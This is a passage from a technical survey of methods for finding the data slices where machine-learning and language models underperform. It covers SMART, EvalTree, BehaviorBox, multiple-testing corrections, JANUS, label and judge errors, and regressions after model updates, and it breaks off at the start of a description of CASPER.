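A doctor who reviews a cancer model would check its results for older patients before checking them by eye colour. Rauba, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Aware Testing*, tried to give an automatic search this kind of background knowledge. Their system, SMART, works on tables. The user supplies the data, the model and, if desired, a sentence about the task. SMART then takes four steps:

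1. A language model, GPT-4 in the main experiments, reads the column names and a summary of the data and suggests where the model might fail, with reasons.
2. It turns each suggestion into a condition, such as "age is at least 72".
3. The system measures the model's accuracy on the examples that meet the condition and discards suggestions that the data don't support.
4. It writes a report on the rest.

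On one set of medical records, GPT-4 suggested that the model would do worse for elderly patients, patients whose doctors had held off on aggressive treatment, and patients with several illnesses. Accuracy in the first two groups differed from the average by 19 and 20 percentage points. For patients with several illnesses, the difference was under 3 points and could easily have been chance.

Rauba and colleagues then compared the top slice from each method on new data about prostate cancer. A logistic regression model's accuracy on SMART's slice differed from its accuracy on the rest of the data by 37 points. The gap was 26 points for SliceLine's slice and 1 point for Slice Finder's. When the researchers left out the third step, SMART's gap fell to 17 points, below SliceLine's. The improvement therefore came from checking GPT-4's first guesses against the data, since the guesses alone were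 not especially good.

The measure in this comparison gives a high score to any slice on which the model's performance is far from average, whether better or worse. The statistical test, as Rauba and colleagues define it, also ignores the direction of the gap, so a developer who uses the method should check whether the model does better or worse on each slice.

Another experiment simulated people with five attributes (gender, race, age, income and education) and damaged a model's predictions for one, two or three of five subgroups. SMART's miss rate was 0% with one damaged subgroup and 38% with three, compared with 25% and 70% for SliceLine. This is a fairly easy test for a language model, though, because anyone would think to check all five attributes.

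SMART needs meaningful column names. In the credit-card data that Chung and colleagues used, most columns have names like "V14", which would give a language model almost no information. SMART can also miss weaknesses that nobody would have a reason to predict, such as a fault in how one hospital's computer stored dates. SliceLine could find that fault if the table recorded the hospital. SMART cost less than $0.50 for 100 suggestions in 2024, so it is easy to run both methods.

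The second step needs columns, which text doesn't have. An evaluator could pass each suggestion to a tool like SemSlicer, but SMART doesn't do this.

### Sorting questions by the ability they test

*EvalTree*, the 2025 method that arranges benchmark questions in a tree, uses a language model to describe the data rather than to guess at failures. It needs the questions and the evaluated model's score on each one. A language model first writes a short description of the ability each question requires, and the method turns these descriptions into embeddings. It then splits the questions into clusters and splits each cluster again, choosing at each step the number of clusters that best separates the descriptions. Finally, a language model names each branch by summarising the branches below it.

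The evaluator sets an accuracy threshold, say 60%, and the method tests each branch against it, starting from the top. A branch with 10 correct answers out of 20 isn't clearly below the threshold, because a model with 60% accuracy would score that low about a quarter of the time. With 100 correct out of 200, the chance is less than 1%. The method doesn't correct for testing many branches. It reports a branch only if all of its larger sub-branches are also below the threshold. If the model does badly at algebra overall but handles basic arithmetic well, the search moves down and might report "abstract algebra" instead.

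MATH is a collection of competition problems. GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from 2024, correctly answered 75.1% of the questions about combinations and arrangements, but 49.1% of the questions about geometric relationships that call for trigonometry.

Unlike Domino, *EvalTree* builds its groups without looking at the model's errors, so the same tree works for any model, and a branch can't look weak just because the clustering gathered errors into it. But the method can only find weaknesses that correspond to the abilities in the descriptions. The language model that writes the descriptions is prompted to leave out a question's specific content, so two algebra problems get similar descriptions even if one has a confusing negation. If the model being evaluated fails whenever there is a negation, its errors will be scattered across the tree.

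It is hard to check whether a method has found every weakness when nobody knows the full list. *EvalTree* therefore tests its method on made-up results for an imaginary model with ten known weaknesses at different levels of detail. The method recovered these weaknesses better than two earlier methods for most list lengths. It also cost less to run. The language model costs of naming 20 weaknesses on MATH were roughly 8 and 20 times as high for the other two methods.

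A model can score poorly on a branch because of flawed votes rather than a weakness in the model, much as wrong labels can make a slice look like a failing one. When the researchers built a tree for Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, GPT-4 ranked below much smaller models on a branch about inclusive and ethical communication. The branch contained many requests for toxic text, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused.

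### Where do two language models differ?

When a model writes text, it may not be clear which words count as errors. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing two models. It runs both on the same documents and records the probability each model assigns to each word. A good language model assigns high probability to the words that actually come next. The usual summary of these probabilities is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the words on average, so lower is better.

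The method adds the two probabilities to an embedding of the word in its context, making a list of 770 numbers. It then trains a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild each list from a few of its 3,000 components, about 50 for a typical word. One component might be active for exclamation marks after emotional statements, another for "were" in phrases like "if you were". Because the probabilities are only two of the 770 numbers, the network could easily rebuild most of each list without capturing them, so Tjuatja and Neubig scale the probabilities up until they account for 70% of the input's magnitude.

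For each component, the method collects up to 50 of the words that activate it most strongly. It keeps this group of words if one model's probabilities are typically higher by more than 0.1, or by a factor of more than about 2.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then labels the groups, and the researchers correct or discard bad labels.

One study compared Llama 2 and OLMo 2, two model families from 2023 and 2024, on about 80 million words. The 13-billion-parameter versions had almost the same perplexity, 8.77 and 8.76, and the smaller versions were also nearly equal. Yet these comparisons produced more distinct groups than any others. OLMo was better at predicting commas and semicolons in certain contexts, and Llama was better at predicting quotation marks and tabs.

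The reverse also happened when Llama's 7-billion-parameter model was trained for chat. Its perplexity rose from 9.9 to 13.9, but the chat version did better in 17 of the 26 groups, many of which involved conversation, narrative style or set phrases. The groups show where the models consistently differ, but counting them can't show which model is better overall, since one group may cover far more text than another.

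To see whether the differences carry over to the models' own writing, Tjuatja and Neubig had the two 13-billion-parameter models write 500 texts each without a prompt. They picked eight strings, such as tabs and "https", that one model had predicted better, and checked whether that model also used them more. It did, by a statistically significant margin, for six of the eight. One of the other two, "morrow" as in the old spelling "to-morrow", never appeared in these texts, but in a larger set of 5,000, Llama wrote it 20 times and OLMo never did.

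BehaviorBox needs the probability of every word from both models, which companies often don't provide for commercial models. It also can't find a weakness shared by the two models, because their probabilities would be equally low. A difference in predicting commas is weak evidence of which model gives more correct answers. A user could take the groups as ideas for slices and test them on a task that matters.

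### Labelling examples to learn a slice

People can often recognise a pattern from one or two errors. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 whether London or Montreal is further north, and it wrongly answered Montreal. They suspected that the model associates cold places with the north. When they asked whether someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go north or south, it wrongly answered "South". Their method aims to find more examples of such a pattern with as little human effort as possible.

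The method needs a labelled dataset, a numerical representation of each text and a person who can say whether an example belongs to the slice. The person judges a few examples, and a small classifier learns from those answers. The person then judges the example about which the classifier is least certain, and the classifier is updated with the answer. After many rounds, the classifier can be used as a slicing function to sort the remaining examples.

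Zhang and colleagues tested this on online comments from a toxicity dataset, using representations from inside Llama 3.1. Slices defined by identity, such as comments about women or Christians, took only a few hundred membership labels to learn, probably because they contain particular words. Slices defined by readers' reactions, such as "disagree" and "sad", were harder to learn. The best result for "disagree" was 85.8% accuracy with 250 of the 12,504 available labels (2%), from a neural network that needed careful tuning. A simpler classifier reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels when it used features from a sparse autoencoder instead of the model's raw activations.

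Asking about uncertain examples worked better than asking about random ones, but the 85.8% accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the comments belonged to the slice. If the share was 14.2%, a classifier that always answered "no" would have the same accuracy. If it was 0.5%, that classifier would be 99.5% accurate without finding any members of the slice. Precision and recall would show how well the method finds them. The 85.8% is also the highest test accuracy that any setting reached, so a team that had to choose its settings in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

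Despite the method's name, people had defined all of these slices beforehand, and the dataset recorded which comments belonged to each. The experiments therefore show how to learn a known slice from few labels, which is useful when no keyword or query can capture it. They don't show that the method can find a slice nobody has thought of, because the person answering the questions has to know what to look for. In the geography example, somebody would already have to suspect that GPT-5 confuses cold with north.

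## How can a real weakness be told from a chance one?

Some of the slices that look worst in a search for error slices look bad only by chance. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 10% on every kind of input, and an evaluator tests it on 20 separate slices of 50 examples each. On average, the worst of the 20 slices will have a measured error rate of about 18.5%. If the evaluator retested that slice on 50 new examples of the same kind, its measured error rate would average 10%.

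Using the same data to select a result and to estimate its size biases the estimate upwards, as Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*. People who run online experiments call this the winner's curse. The bias grows with the noise in the data and shrinks as the true effect gets larger. In simulations in *Valuing Winners* (2026), it was largest when samples were small and results were nearly tied. Both conditions are common in slice searches, because rare slices have few examples and a decent model has nearly the same error rate on most slices.

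A false discovery is a slice reported as weak whose high error rate is due to chance. A test at the 5% level produces a false discovery for about one in twenty slices that have no real weakness. With eight independent tests of such slices, the chance of at least one false discovery is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%, as Chung and colleagues point out. The company with ten recorded properties per customer message has 1,175 slices with one or two conditions. Even if the model has no weak slices, the test will flag about 59 of them. Because the slices overlap, the false discoveries come in clusters, but the average is still about 59.

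A high error rate on one slice is weaker evidence of a real weakness when more slices were searched to find it. In the CivilComments sample, the classifier got 12 of the 48 comments about Black people wrong, when evenly spread errors would have given about three. Chance alone would produce 12 or more errors roughly once in 25,000 times. This is convincing for one of eight slices chosen in advance. But chance would produce at least one result this extreme in nearly 5% of searches through 1,175 such slices. Anyone who reports a weak slice should also report how many slices they tried.

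### Two ways to limit false discoveries

The usual tests produce a p-value, which is how often chance alone would create a gap at least as large as the one observed. The simplest correction for running many tests, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% level by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but with 1,175 slices it requires a p-value below about 0.00004, which few rare slices can reach.

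The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure allows some false alarms but limits the false discovery rate, which is the fraction of reported slices that are false alarms, averaged over many repeated audits. The evaluator chooses a limit q, such as 5%, and then follows three steps.

1. Compute a p-value for every slice and sort them from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the p-value at each rank r with q × r / L, where L is the number of slices tested.
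3. Find the last slice in the order whose p-value is within its limit, and report that slice and all those before it.

Here are the six smallest p-values in an imaginary audit of ten slices, with q at 5%. The other four are above 0.2.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within its limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | no |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | yes |
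| 5 | 0.034 | 0.025 | no |
| 6 | 0.046 | 0.030 | no |

The procedure reports the first four slices, including the third, whose p-value is above its own limit. Uncorrected tests at the 5% level would report six, and Bonferroni's correction would report one. The reasoning is that if none of the ten slices were weak, about 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 of them would have p-values below 0.02, and 0.2 is 5% of the four reported. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of dependence between them.

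Yang and colleagues' results for the eight identity groups in CivilComments hold up fairly well after correction for multiple testing. Five of the eight p-values were below 0.05. With the false discovery rate (q) set at 10%, the Benjamini-Hochberg limit for the fifth-smallest p-value is 0.0625, so the procedure would report all five groups.

Benjamini-Hochberg needs all the p-values at once, but Slice Finder tests slices one after another and stops when it has found enough. Chung and colleagues therefore used alpha-investing, a method by the statisticians Foster and Stine that treats the permitted error as a budget. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) gives the rules. The search starts with a budget, say 0.05, and picks a significance level α for each test. A test that finds nothing subtracts α / (1 − α) from the budget, a discovery adds up to 0.05,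 and testing stops when the budget reaches zero. Without these additions, the significance levels would shrink towards zero and the search would eventually miss nearly everything, a problem researchers call "alpha-death", according to *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020).

In the next example, the search stakes half of its budget on each test.

| Test | Budget before | Level α | p-value | Discovery? | Budget after |
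|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.024 | 0.001 | yes | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.048 | 0.030 | yes | 0.150 |
| 3 | 0.150 | 0.070 | 0.200 | no | 0.075 |
| 4 | 0.075 | 0.036 | 0.040 | no | 0.038 |

The order of testing matters, because the fourth slice would have counted as a discovery if it had come third. Slice Finder tests simple, large slices first and stakes its whole budget on each test, on the assumption that most real weaknesses turn up early. In this example it would report the first two slices, lose the budget on the third and never properly test the fourth.

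Alpha-investing also gives a different guarantee. It limits the average number of false discoveries divided by the average number of all discoveries (plus one, with this starting budget). According to *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016), this ratio can be far from the false discovery rate. Suppose half of all searches report one false slice each, and the other half report 99 real ones each. The ratio is about 1%, even though half of the searches report only a false slice.

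### Why a holdout set is still necessary

Both procedures determine which slices to report, but neither corrects the measured lifts, which selection has exaggerated. They also count only the tests they are given. If an evaluator reads the errors, notices many long questions, and sets the cut-off at 15 words because that gives the largest gap, the procedure counts one test when there were dozens. Domino has a similar problem, since it uses the errors to form its groups.

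A holdout set, meaning examples set aside during the search, deals with both problems. The luck that made a slice look bad in the first examples doesn't carry over to the new ones. Repantis and colleagues searched half of a benchmark of questions about long documents and found that the model's error rate was 36 points lower on documents with a high density of names. In the other half, the difference was only 5 points. The first result had a p-value of 0.008, which would be convincing for a single test. But they had tested 34 properties, and the result wasn't significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction either.

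A holdout set works only once. If the evaluator changes the definition of a slice after seeing the holdout result, those examples have become part of the search, and the next check needs new ones.

### JANUS: comparing real properties with shuffled ones

In June 2026, Repantis and colleagues published JANUS, a procedure that combines a correction for many tests with a holdout check. It works on yes/no properties, such as "the question has more words than the median".

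1. Fix the list of properties before looking at any errors, and split the examples into a discovery set and a holdout set.
2. Compute the lift of each property on the discovery set.
3. Make decoys. To make one, pick a property at random and shuffle its yes/no values among the examples, leaving the model's errors where they are. The decoy's slice has the same size as the real one but no connection with the errors, so any lift it has is luck.
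4. For each possible threshold, count the real properties and the decoys whose lift is at least that large in either direction. Estimate what proportion of the real ones are false, and choose the lowest threshold at which the estimate is at most 10%.
5. Recompute the lift of the selected properties on the holdout set. Confirm a property if its lift has the same sign as before and is at least 10 points, and if there are enough examples both inside and outside the slice.

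With L real properties, K decoys, and R and D for the numbers of each that pass the threshold,

estimated false discovery proportion = (L / K) × D / R

Suppose 6 of 10 real properties and 10 of 200 decoys have a lift of at least 25 points. Chance would then account for about 10 × 10/200 = 0.5 of the six, or an estimated 8%.

In the table-lookup experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 65% of the questions with long lookup chains wrong, compared with 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed six of ten properties, five of which were the related long-chain patterns. The sixth was a strength, since the model made fewer errors when the rows it needed came near the end of their tables (22.5% against 50.0%). The winner's curse still affected the three largest lifts, which fell from 67, 55 and 44 points on the discovery set to 48, 42 and 34 on the holdout set, while the three smaller ones all grew. Several errors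 also suggest what goes wrong, because in them the model gave the key from an intermediate table and never reached the renewal code.

Repantis and colleagues then tested the same model on two public benchmarks: MuSiQue, whose questions combine facts from several paragraphs, and LongBench v2, whose questions are about long documents. They checked 7 properties on 150 MuSiQue questions and 41 properties on 115 of the shorter LongBench v2 questions. None of the properties passed the discovery stage, so JANUS confirmed no weaknesses. SliceLine, run on the same answers, found groups with error rates of 55% to 57% on MuSiQue and 85% to 93% on LongBench v2.

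The error rates in the MuSiQue groups are not very striking, because the model was wrong on 44% of all the questions. On LongBench v2, chance could explain the group with a 93% error rate, even though the model was wrong on 51% of the questions overall. That group combines three conditions: a shorter document, a large overlap in wording between question and document, and few names. With 40 yes/no properties, there are about 79,000 ways to combine three conditions. In a group of 15 examples, chance would produce 14 or more errors about once in 1,500 times, so roughly 50 of 79,000 such groups would look this bad even if the model had no real weakness.

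The decoys had no advantage over standard methods. Permutation tests calculate how often randomly reassigning the labels would give a lift this large. Combined with Benjamini-Hochberg at 10%, they selected the same six properties in the table-lookup experiment and none on the public benchmarks. When the researchers shuffled the errors 50,000 times so that every finding was false, the standard method confirmed at least one property in about 1.5% of runs, and JANUS did in 2.6% to 8.5%. JANUS was worst on LongBench v2, where it had only 100 decoys for 41 properties. With so few, all the decoys can easily fall short of a lift that chance could produce, and the estimated proportion of false discoveries is then zero. Using 1,000 decoys cut the false reports there by more than half. For yes/no properties, then, an evaluator may as well use permutation tests with Benjamini-Hochberg and add the holdout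 check.

### How small a weakness can such an audit detect?

An audit that confirms no weakness may have too few examples to detect one. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits of the same sizes in which one property raised the error rate from 40% to 50%. JANUS confirmed this weakness in 3.3% of simulations with the table-lookup settings, 3.7% with the MuSiQue settings and 1.5% with the LongBench v2 settings. To confirm a real weakness 80% of the time, it needed a gap of 36 to 37 points with the first two settings and 46 to 47 points with the third. The empty results on the public benchmarks are therefore almost no evidence about moderate weaknesses. With the LongBench v2 settings, JANUS was more likely to report a false weakness when none existed (8.5%) than to confirm a real 10-point gap.

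Part of the difficulty comes from requiring a holdout lift of at least 10 points. A true gap of exactly 10 points would fail that check about half the time, however large the sample. An evaluator who cares about 10-point gaps has to lower the minimum as well as collect more labels.

These simulations used properties that half of the examples have, which is the easiest case. JANUS required at least eight examples on each side in each half of the table-lookup data. For a slice with a 0.5% share, meeting that requirement would take about 3,200 labelled examples, even before testing whether the slice's lift was real. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a content moderation system, had too few examples from one group. The system wrongly flagged 2 of 12 harmless items in an unidentified language and 4 of 46 in English, a gap of 8 percentage points. The audit had about an 11% chance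 of detecting a real difference of that size. That chance would have reached 80% only if the system had flagged nearly half of the harmless items in the unidentified language.

### Do people draw the right conclusion from a slice?

The statistical checks need a slice with a definition. Domino and similar methods return a group of examples, and a person has to work out what they have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested how often people get this right, using a model that detects objects such as skis and broccoli in photographs. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of 20 photographs and wrote down where they thought the model underperformed. Of the 60 groups in the study, 20 came from Domino, 20 came from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and 20 were random samples of the model's errors. The students didn't know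 which were which.

The researchers then looked for other photographs that fitted each description. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these was at least 20 points below its accuracy on photographs of that object in general. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

| Source of the photographs | Correct hypotheses | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
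| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 |
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 |

Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. Even with Domino, more than a quarter of the hypotheses were wrong. The true share may be higher, because the researchers seem to have taken the photographs used to check the hypotheses from the same collection that the methods had searched. If those photographs included some of the original errors, the hypotheses would look more accurate than they were.

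How well a group fitted its description was almost unrelated to whether the hypothesis was correct. The correlation between the number of matching photographs and correctness was 0.06. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched, 60% of hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for the two methods overall. This makes sense because a method that groups similar errors may collect only the photographs a model missed. Suppose a model misses a few photographs of skis near trees but handles hundreds of others like them well. The description "skis near trees" may then fit the group perfectly, even though the hypothesis that the model fails on such photographs is false.

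The three students who looked at each group also often disagreed. All three gave the same explanation for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, and each gave a different one for 30%. A description of a discovered slice is therefore a guess, which the evaluator has to test by turning it into a slicing function and measuring the lift on fresh examples, including those the model gets right.

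### When the reference answer is wrong

A holdout set rules out luck, but it has the same kinds of labelling mistakes as the data used for the search, so a slice with many wrong labels will look weak in both.

A search for failures also tends to pick out examples with wrong labels. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs that people have since relabelled. About 11% of the original labels were wrong, but among the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, 61% had wrong labels. These figures imply that wrongly labelled images were about 12 times as likely as correctly labelled ones to be missed by every classifier.

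Text benchmarks have the same problem. *From Small to Large* (2026) found 107 medical questions that all twelve language models in its comparison answered incorrectly, and published three as examples. One refers to a figure that the dataset doesn't contain, and another has a garbled answer marked as correct. In all three, the models agreed with one another and disagreed with the answer key, which is a good reason to check the key. No doctor had reviewed the questions, so the number of defective ones among the 107 is unknown. According to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), newer benchmarks also repeat mistakes from older ones such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, sometimes in many variants of the same question. A slice defined by the source of its questions could therefore look weak because of one old mistake.

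The largest recent check by experts is in physics. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review questions from six benchmarks and decide whether the model, the grader or the question was at fault for each apparent error. For the three benchmarks built from public exercises and exams, they reviewed questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. The model was at fault in only 4 of those 152 failures. In one of the others, the model gave a rope's tension as P/(3√6), which equals the reference answer of √6P/18, but an automatic grader that compares how expressions are written marked it wrong. Such a grader could easily make "answers that contain a square root" look like an error slice.

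GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts, rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after physicists reviewed questions that the model had failed. Nearly all of the rise comes from removing questions. The model averaged about 96 correct answers out of 202 before the review and 91 out of 116 afterwards. The corrected score is probably somewhat too high, because the physicists did not review flawed questions on which the model happened to match a wrong key. An evaluator who checks the labels in a weak slice should also check some of the apparent successes.

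### When the judge is less accurate on some slices

A language model that acts as the judge of answers can also distort the gap between two slices. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) works through a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the true accuracy is a,

measured accuracy = 0.9a + 0.3(1 − a) = 0.3 + 0.6a

Suppose a judge marks 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong answers as correct. A slice with a true accuracy of 55% would then score 63%, and one with 95% would score 87%, so the real gap of 40 points would shrink to 24. As long as the judge's error rates are the same on both slices, they can make a weakness look smaller but can't create one.

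Judges are often not equally accurate, though. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge the reasoning of a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, on multiple-choice questions with known answers, after removing the final answer from the reasoning.

| Subject | True accuracy | Accuracy according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 76.6% | 69.9% |
| Mathematics | 73.8% | 77.6% |
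| Engineering | 39.3% | 47.6% |
| Law | 33.4% | 72.3% |

Gemma was 43 points less accurate in law than in biology, but the judge rated it slightly higher in law. The judge accepted about 72% of the wrong answers in law and rejected a quarter of the correct ones in biology. An evaluator who sliced by subject and trusted the judge would have missed the model's worst subject.

The labels used to correct a judge's scores have to come from the slice and model being evaluated. When Fiedler corrected Gemma's biology score using the judge's error rates on another model's answers, the result was 24%, a far worse estimate than the uncorrected 70%.

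Judges' accuracy also varies by language. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had seven models choose the better of two answers in 15 languages. The judges were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where two of them did little better than guessing. A judge that guesses in Yoruba will rate any two systems as equally good in that language, however different they are. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) gave judges the easier task of deciding whether a model had complied with or refused a request for misinformation. They agreed with human annotators more than 85% of the time in most languages, but noticeably less in Igbo.

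A judge with a good overall score can still make more errors on some slices than on others. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) examined an automatic scorer that looked for unsupported claims in answers about films, cities and scientists that don't exist. Its F1 was 0.916 over all 288 responses, but the share of acceptable responses it wrongly flagged ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six prompt wordings. In a larger set of matched responses, the scorer found 9.3 points more unsupported claims after a prompt that expressed certainty than after a neutral one, while the reference rater found a difference of 2.3 points. The reference rater was also a language model, so the true difference is unknown.

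The range from 2.6% to 33.3% could be due to chance, as could the results in a list of weak slices. Each prompt had only 48 responses, and the largest of the 15 differences between prompts was not significant after a correction for multiple tests. Crayton recommends checking the judge separately in each group an evaluator wants to compare, and estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in its false alarm rate would take about 292 acceptable responses from each group.

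## How are slices used when a model is repaired or replaced?

A new version of a model can do better on average but much worse on one slice. Suppose a team runs an old and a new version on the same 5,000 test items. The new version fixes 90 of the old one's errors and makes 40 new ones, so overall accuracy rises by one point. But 30 of the new errors and only 5 of the fixes fall in one slice of 100 items, so accuracy on that slice drops by 25 points.

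| | Items | Fixed | Newly broken | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The slice | 100 | 5 | 30 | −25.0 |
| Everything else | 4,900 | 85 | 10 | +1.5 |
| Whole test set | 5,000 | 90 | 40 | +1.0 |

The slice makes up 2% of the test set, so its collapse takes only half a point off the overall gain.

### Counting fixed and broken items

The table comes from a paired comparison, in which both versions answer the same items and the team compares their results on each one. If the update made no real difference, an item whose result changed would be as likely to be fixed as broken. A fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 30 to 5 only about once in 45,000 sets of 35 flips, so the damage to this slice is real.

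Pairing also makes small differences easier to detect. With n items, f fixed and b broken,

standard error of the change in accuracy = √(f + b − (f − b)²/n) / n

For the whole test set, this gives a standard error of 0.23 points. If the old version were 90% accurate and the team had tested the two versions on separate sets of 5,000 items, the standard error would be 0.59 points, and the one-point gain could easily be due to chance.

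Researchers call an item that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) counted negative flips for updates to BERT. On the Quora duplicate-question task, a larger BERT was 0.35 points more accurate than the standard one, but 2.82% of the items were negative flips, eight times the gain. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) found that in tasks with more complex outputs, negative flips made up as many as three in ten of a new model's errors. *RAGFlip* (2026) applies the same kind of count to search queries when a team replaces a retriever, the component that finds documents.

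These counts need a baseline because any retraining breaks some items. When Xie and colleagues retrained the same BERT from a different random starting point, it broke 2.32% of the Quora items, more than the 1.98% that broke when they switched to RoBERTa.

This routine breakage may be concentrated in particular kinds of input. Xie and colleagues also ran CheckList tests on the Quora models. The old BERT never failed on question pairs that differed only by a synonym. Larger BERTs trained from five random starting points got 77% of these pairs wrong on average, with a standard deviation of 26 points. Models tended to pass or fail nearly all the cases in a test, depending on the starting point. Slices are therefore worth checking even after a routine retraining that barely changes the average score.

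### When answers vary from run to run

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so a difference between single runs may be due to chance. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked successive versions of two small open models the same 2,000 exam questions, ten times each. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. Counting only differences larger than the estimated noise, Qwen 3 was right more often than Qwen 2.5 on 306 questions and less often on 254. The median change among these questions was 90 percentage points, or nine answers out of ten.

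Cacioli reports that the 254 losses are within the range of chance, which extends to 299. But 299 is also about the upper limit for losses if each of the 560 changes were equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The test seems to have checked only whether gains outnumbered losses. It can't show that the losses were noise, and a 90-point change rarely happens by chance in ten runs.

For Llama, Cacioli compared the repeated runs with a single run of each version. A quarter of the changes in the single runs weren't reliable, and the single runs missed 42% of the reliable changes. Three runs per question would have been enough for fairly consistent results.

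Llama 3.1 got worse in physics and Qwen 3 in law, while both improved in economics and psychology. The evidence for Qwen 3's decline in law is weak. In that subject, 0.8 questions improved for each one that got worse. If a quarter of the 560 changed questions were in law, about 62 improved and 78 got worse. A split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five if each changed question were equally likely to improve or get worse.

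Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to predict which answers would break in six updates of open models. They used signals such as the new model's confidence and how far its probabilities had moved from the old model's. No signal worked best across all tasks and updates. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they highlight had a clear net gain, of 1.8 points (three problems) on a set of 164 programming problems, and they had chosen the signal after seeing the results.

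Falling back to the old model for a slice is simpler if a slicing function can recognise the slice from the input. In the example with 5,000 items, keeping the old model for the damaged slice would raise the overall gain from 1 point to 1.5. But the team would have to keep two models running, and any request that the slicing function wrongly sent to the old model would not benefit from the update.

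### Tests that fail by slice

Nearly every update to a language model breaks some items, so a single failed test can't be treated as a sign of a new bug, as it usually can in ordinary software. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, argue that a test should instead cover a slice and fail only when the slice's score drops by more than a threshold.

One study examined ten possible updates within OpenAI's long-superseded GPT-3.5 family on detecting toxic text. The updates changed 10.9% of predictions from correct to incorrect. In a set of 174 discussions from the code-sharing site GitHub, toxic discussions made up 90% of these new errors but only 42.5% of the set.

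One of these updates, from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003, lowered average accuracy by 17 points on the GitHub discussions and raised it by 12 points on general online comments. The newer model was probably more reluctant to call anything toxic, which could explain both results. Only 4% of the general comments were toxic, so calling a comment harmless was nearly always right there, but it was often wrong on GitHub. A team that used only the general comments would have seen a clear improvement. Separate scores for toxic and harmless text would have revealed the change in either dataset.

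The effect of an update on a slice can also depend on the prompt. Another update lowered accuracy on the general comments by 9.6 points with a simple instruction but raised it by 4.1 points when the prompt also included two examples. When accuracy on a slice falls, a team should try other prompts before rejecting the new model.

### AutoSlicer: a check before release

Ma and colleagues used slices that were already recorded in the data. Liu, Rosen and Suganthan (2022), in *AutoSlicer*, describe a tool from Google that searches for damaged slices automatically. One intended user is an engineer whose model retrains on new data every day and who must check each version before it goes into service. AutoSlicer can compare each slice with the whole dataset, or compare the old and new versions on the same slice. The second comparison works like this:

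1. Form slices from combinations of recorded properties, with at most three conditions in the experiments, and drop those below a minimum size.
2. Compute the chosen metric for both versions on each slice and take the difference.
3. Repeat this on resampled copies of the data, in which each example counts zero, one or more times at random. The experiments used 20 copies.
4. Report the slices where the difference is large compared with its variation between copies.

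Slice Finder and SliceLine handle only metrics that average a score over examples. AutoSlicer gathers the predictions and labels for each slice first, so it can also compute precision, F1 and AUC (a measure of how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones). These metrics matter when one answer is rare in a slice, because a new version of the model that never gives that answer can still be highly accurate.

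The user sets the minimum slice size, which is 1 by default. On a dataset of 3,621 electricity records, raising it to 50 cut the number of slices to check by 58.3%. A higher minimum also keeps the test from treating one broken item as overwhelming evidence. If a slice contains a single item and the new version breaks it, every resampled copy that includes the item shows the same loss, so there is no variation. But a minimum of 50 leaves out rare slices.

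AutoSlicer's reports also need a correction for the number of slices tested, but Liu and colleagues don't describe one. In one experiment, an exhaustive search of 63,861 slices at the 1% significance level reported 303 weak ones, and chance alone could produce about that many. All the experiments used tabular data and compared slices with the whole dataset, so they don't show how well the tool detects damage from a model update.

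### CASPER: choosing what to retest

Running a full test set on a new version takes little compute for a small classifier but a lot for an agent that may need dozens of steps per task. *CASPER*, published in August 2026, describes a method for finding the slices where a change has made performance worse without rerunning the full test set, and tests it on a coding agent (a language model that can run commands on a computer) using 500 real bug reports from 12 Python projects.

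1. Run the old version on all 500 bugs and keep the logs.
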